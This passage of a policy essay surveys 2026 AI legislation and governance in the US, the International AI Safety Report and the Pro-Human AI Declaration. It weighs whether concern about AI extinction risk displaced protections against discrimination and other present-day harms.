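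The prime minister's warning is about loss of control, but most of the proposed compact could also apply to present-day harms. Whether the independent checks cover discrimination depends on what the governments negotiate. He also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had asked for in September. Waiting for those principles delays binding rules on every kind of AI risk, including extinction.

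### The United States

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. In September 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The Trump administration dismissed warnings about AI and national security for months before changing course. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) links the change to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks.

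One early proposal would have added protection against some AI harms while removing protection against others. In June a bipartisan group released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which contained federal rules for frontier AI. According to Roll Call (2026), it would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group focused on AI safety, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, according to ArcaMax. But he opposed it because state laws on child safety and consumer protection did "far more for Americans". Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought overriding so many state laws made it harmful on balance.

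In July, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act proposed narrower limits on state AI laws. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), that version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports, but left alone their general laws, protections for minors and rules on how people use AI. It would therefore have displaced mainly state laws on catastrophic risk, such as California's.

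By December the trade had disappeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two new proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None of the three would override stronger state laws. Rep. Sara Jacobs' office calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

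| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |
| Limits on the pace of progress | None | None | The regulator could set them |
| Republican sponsor | None | None | One |

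SAFE would also make developers liable when their models harm others through unintended actions. Its main weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the government could halt a dangerous model almost immediately. At the rate METR measured, AI time horizons would double five times in those 18 months, from 27 hours to about five months of skilled work.

The July version of FRONTIER defines most precisely which harms count. A risk is "catastrophic" if a frontier model could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The threshold in Saeri and colleagues' study is 20,000 times as high as 50 deaths, and many airplane crashes kill more than 50 people, so a legislator could vote for the bill without believing that AI might cause extinction.

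The definition still excludes most harms to fairness and liberty. The incident has to involve a weapon, an AI that commits something like a serious crime without human oversight, or an AI that escapes control. If an insurer's software wrongly refused care to fifty patients in fifty hospitals and all of them died, their deaths would not count. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it would not cover a president's use of AI to monitor his critics under a permissive law.

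FRONTIER's enforcement would be strict, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The July version has several of the safeguards that approval powers need. An emergency order would expire after 45 or 90 days, the government would have to justify it at a hearing, and the company could challenge the order in court.

The same legislators sometimes work on both kinds of harm. In September, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that he had been hearing about "the existential threat to humankind" for years. Three months earlier, the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) had announced a bill that would require chatbot companies to undergo yearly child safety audits and notify parents when a child was in danger.

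Broad civil rights bills have been much less successful in Congress. Senator Edward Markey's AI Civil Rights Act would forbid companies to use discriminatory algorithms in areas such as jobs, housing and health care, and would require independent audits of algorithms before and after companies start using them. Markey first introduced it in 2024, and Congress has not passed it. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would require companies to assess the effects of software that makes important decisions, has failed repeatedly since 2019.

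Colorado's law came closest to filling the gap. As passed in 2024, it required developers and users of such software to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and it put the state's attorney general in charge of enforcement. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations about its effect on the industry. The legislature then delayed it and later cut it back.

The federal government opposed such laws on principle. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop giving priority to cases of "disparate impact", in which a practice disadvantages a group, even without intent. Most algorithmic discrimination takes this form, because software has no intentions. That December, in an order against state AI laws, Trump singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, claiming that it might force AI models to produce false results. Concern about extinction would not explain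 either objection.

Narrower protections have survived in some states. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that discriminates, and California adopted rules on automated hiring in 2025. New York City requires independent bias audits of hiring software. California, New York and Illinois are also the three states with frontier safety laws. Their liberal legislatures probably explain most of this overlap, but it still suggests that a state does not have to choose between the two kinds of law.

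### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report gives governments a summary of the evidence on general-purpose AI. It has no legal force, but officials use it to decide what to worry about. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than a hundred experts contribute.

The first full edition, in January 2025, had sections on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and on six other harms: bias, privacy, copyright, environmental damage, the concentration of the AI market and the gap between rich and poor countries. The second edition, in February 2026, has no separate sections on those six. It still covers criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control and effects on jobs, and adds a section on human autonomy.

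The writers explained that they were concentrating on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI's capabilities, and that other bodies, such as a new United Nations scientific panel on AI, could take a broader view. This division of labor is reasonable if governments read the work of both. The new selection still includes several harms that already happen, such as fraud and deepfakes, so the writers did not drop present harms to focus on extinction.

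The omissions weaken the case campaigners can make. In 2025, the groups that protested against the EU's code of practice cited the international report as evidence that experts recognized risks to rights. They would find less to cite in the 2026 edition, even though biased software is no less common.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

A coalition can endorse protections against many harms without having to commit resources to them. In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 pause letter, convened a large group in New Orleans to ratify a set of principles. It published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) in March. The published text contains 33 principles (some reports give 34) under five headings: human control, concentration of power, "the human experience", liberty, and corporate accountability.

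The declaration's strictest principle would prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Other principles include opposition to AI monopolies and "societal lock-in", protection of free speech and privacy, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. This combination of limits on superintelligence and protection from concentrated power is largely consistent with the argument about harms that become existential.

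*This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists an unusually broad group of supporters, including the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, signed alongside Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. People on both sides of the quarrel over AI safety and AI ethics also signed, including Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the industry's present harms.

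The signatories agreed only with the "spirit" of the principles, and the text doesn't rank them. Suppose a ban on superintelligence could work only if governments monitored privately owned chips. The first heading would support the monitoring and the principles on liberty and privacy would count against it, so signatories who agree on every principle could still disagree about what to do. Some also had doubts about the details. The Project Liberty Institute, for example, signed with a note that the provisions on liability and competition needed more work.

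The text doesn't mention extinction or discrimination. Its limits on superintelligence would clearly reduce extinction risk, and some of its accountability principles might help a victim of biased software. But it has no principle against unfair treatment by race or sex, even though it has one against giving AI legal personhood. The coalition's members range from Bannon to the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, and they may have found it easier to agree about AI than about discrimination. If so, they kept the alliance broad by leaving out an explicit protection for the people whom AI ethics researchers most want to protect.

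The Future of Life Institute also commissioned a poll of 1,004 likely American voters, reported in *New Poll* (2026). 80% preferred a program of human control, limits on concentrated power, privacy and accountability, while 10% preferred fast progress with few rules. The institute wrote both descriptions, so the size of the majority means little. The poll also can't show which protection voters would put first, because the first description combined them all. Support for the separate principles it reports ranged only from 69% to 85%.

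Some supporters have since begun to organize. The separate Pro-Human AI Coalition, whose founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, has more than fifty member organizations and wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". One member, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had recorded its objection to the weaker protection of rights in the EU's code of practice. The coalition will have to settle some of the declaration's open questions once it starts to lobby for particular bills.

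### Which cuts came from concern about extinction

No public document shows that a government dropped a protection for liberty, fairness or democracy to focus on preventing extinction. But governments may not state all their reasons, and concern about catastrophe probably played a part in some cases.

| Cut or delay | Main reasons on record | Likely role of concern about extinction |
|---|---|---|
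| EU's high-risk duties | Competitiveness, late standards | None |
| Lower tier for discrimination in the EU's model code | Narrow reading of "systemic risk" | Some, alongside company pressure |
| Bias work at Britain's institute | Priority for the most serious risks | Some, alongside security and politics |
| Colorado's discrimination law | Burden on industry, federal opposition | None |
| Bias and privacy sections in the international report | Focus on emerging risks | Considerable |

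Concern about extinction seems to have influenced priorities most inside expert bodies, which have limited agendas and often employ people who worry about catastrophe. This fits the earlier finding that crowding out is more plausible within one organization than across a whole society. When such a body drops a subject, nobody loses a legal right, but governments may learn less about bias in the most advanced models. The EU and Colorado took much more from ordinary people when they delayed or weakened duties that a regulator could have enforced. They did so to help business or under political pressure.

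The same pressures have hurt work on extinction risk. Companies helped defeat California's first bill on catastrophic risk. In June 2025 the Trump administration removed "safety" from the name of the U.S. AI Safety Institute and told it to promote innovation. When Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, he ended both its protections against discrimination and its reporting rules for the most powerful models.
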